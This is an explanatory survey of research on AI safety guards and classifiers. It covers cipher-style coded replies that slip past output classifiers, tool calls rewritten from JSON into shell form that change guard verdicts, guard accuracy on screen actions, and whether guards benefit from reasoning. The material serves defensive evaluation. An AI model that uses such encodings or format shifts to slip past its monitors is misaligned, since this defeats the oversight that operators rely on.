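An output classifier can miss a harmful reply if the user can decode it and the classifier can't. Anthropic trained its first input classifier to block attempts to set up coded communication, so the reply doesn't have to be decoded. Disguising text also makes the protected model less capable. Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack of this kind and to 32.3% under another. The drops differed so much that attackers could probably find a disguise that reduces capability less. Probes may help, as *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) cites work by Youstra and colleagues in which probes defended against ciphers better than language models did.

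The harm from a tool call comes from the action it triggers, and the text of the call may contain nothing suspicious. A command to delete a file can be what the user wanted or a serious mistake, depending on the file and the request. A moderation check has to run before the tool does, and its input has to include the conversation as well as the call.

The layout of the call matters too. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *ToolRosetta*, took tool calls in JSON and had a program rewrite them as shell commands, the kind that programmers type into a terminal. The tool, its arguments and the rest of the conversation stayed the same. These are the results for harmless calls from AgentDojo:

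| Guard | Flagged in JSON | Change as a shell command |
|---|---|---|
| Safiron | 16% | +47.1 points |
| AgentDoG | 63% | +29.8 points |
| ShieldAgent | 40% | +26.8 points |
| TS-Guard | 8% | +21.2 points |
| StepGuard | 4% | +0.3 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8% | +2.5 points |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0.0 points |

The first five are specialised guards for agents, and the last two are general models acting as guards. An unfamiliar form made the first Prompt Guard miss attacks, but made four of these guards block harmless actions. The first three performed poorly even on JSON, perhaps partly because their developers designed them to judge whole plans or task histories. TS-Guard shows the effect of form most clearly, because it judges single steps and did well on JSON. StepGuard, from the same research group, was hardly affected by the change in form, and five guards are too small a sample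 to explain the difference.

When a forty-line parser converted the commands back into JSON before the check, the original verdicts returned. SafeKeep similarly changes the layout of tool descriptions before its safety check. The parser works because the program's rewriting is reversible, but code that an agent writes freely may have no equivalent JSON call.

Guards do worse when they judge actions on a computer screen. In *OSGuard* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 60.2% accurate at separating allowed actions from unrelated and unsafe ones. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) found that heavier use of predictions about what an action will lead to didn't steadily improve safety and cost much more.

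### Whether a guard needs to reason

Some recent guards write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. To test whether this helps, Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, trained the same models on the same 127,465 conversations with and without the reasoning. The scores are average F1 on public benchmarks:

| Model | Reasoning, then verdict | Verdict only |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1.24 billion parameters | 81.4 | 81.4 |
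| T5, 220 million parameters | 73.0 | 80.0 |
| ModernBERT, 395 million parameters | not applicable | 82.9 |

Reasoning hurt the T5 model and didn't help the Llama model. When Na had a reasoning guard write new reasoning for the same inputs, the verdict changed for only about 5% of them, so the input mostly determined the verdict before the guard wrote any reasoning. With false alarms limited to 1%, the small ModernBERT guard caught 44.8% of harmful cases, while the reasoning guard caught 10.1%.

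Na estimates that the small guard needs about a hundredth of the computation that the reasoning guard does. The real difference is probably smaller, because the estimate treats each generated token as a new pass over the whole input, while servers normally store earlier results. The delay is harder to avoid, because the reasoning guard has to write its tokens one after another.

Na expects reasoning to help more when a verdict takes several steps, combines several rules or requires looking something up. For policies that keep changing, Na favours the small guard because it is cheaper to retrain. But *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) found that reasoning helped when models judged images under changing rules. It raised the average accuracy of Qwen3.5-35B from 60.2% to 67.2%, but increased the time per check from about 0.1 seconds to 13 seconds. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) measured typical times of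 20 to 86 milliseconds for three Llama Guard models and 243 milliseconds for a guard from Nvidia. A 13-second delay might be acceptable for reviewing a reported image, but not for checking every message in a chat.

Na also suggests that public benchmarks may be too easy for reasoning to improve scores. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) provides some support for this, as Qwen3Guard-8B scored 91% on public benchmarks and 34% on new prompts. The guard's accuracy varied by only one point when the researchers put the same test prompts into seven guard templates, so a guard can be stable across formats and still fail on requests unlike those in the benchmarks.
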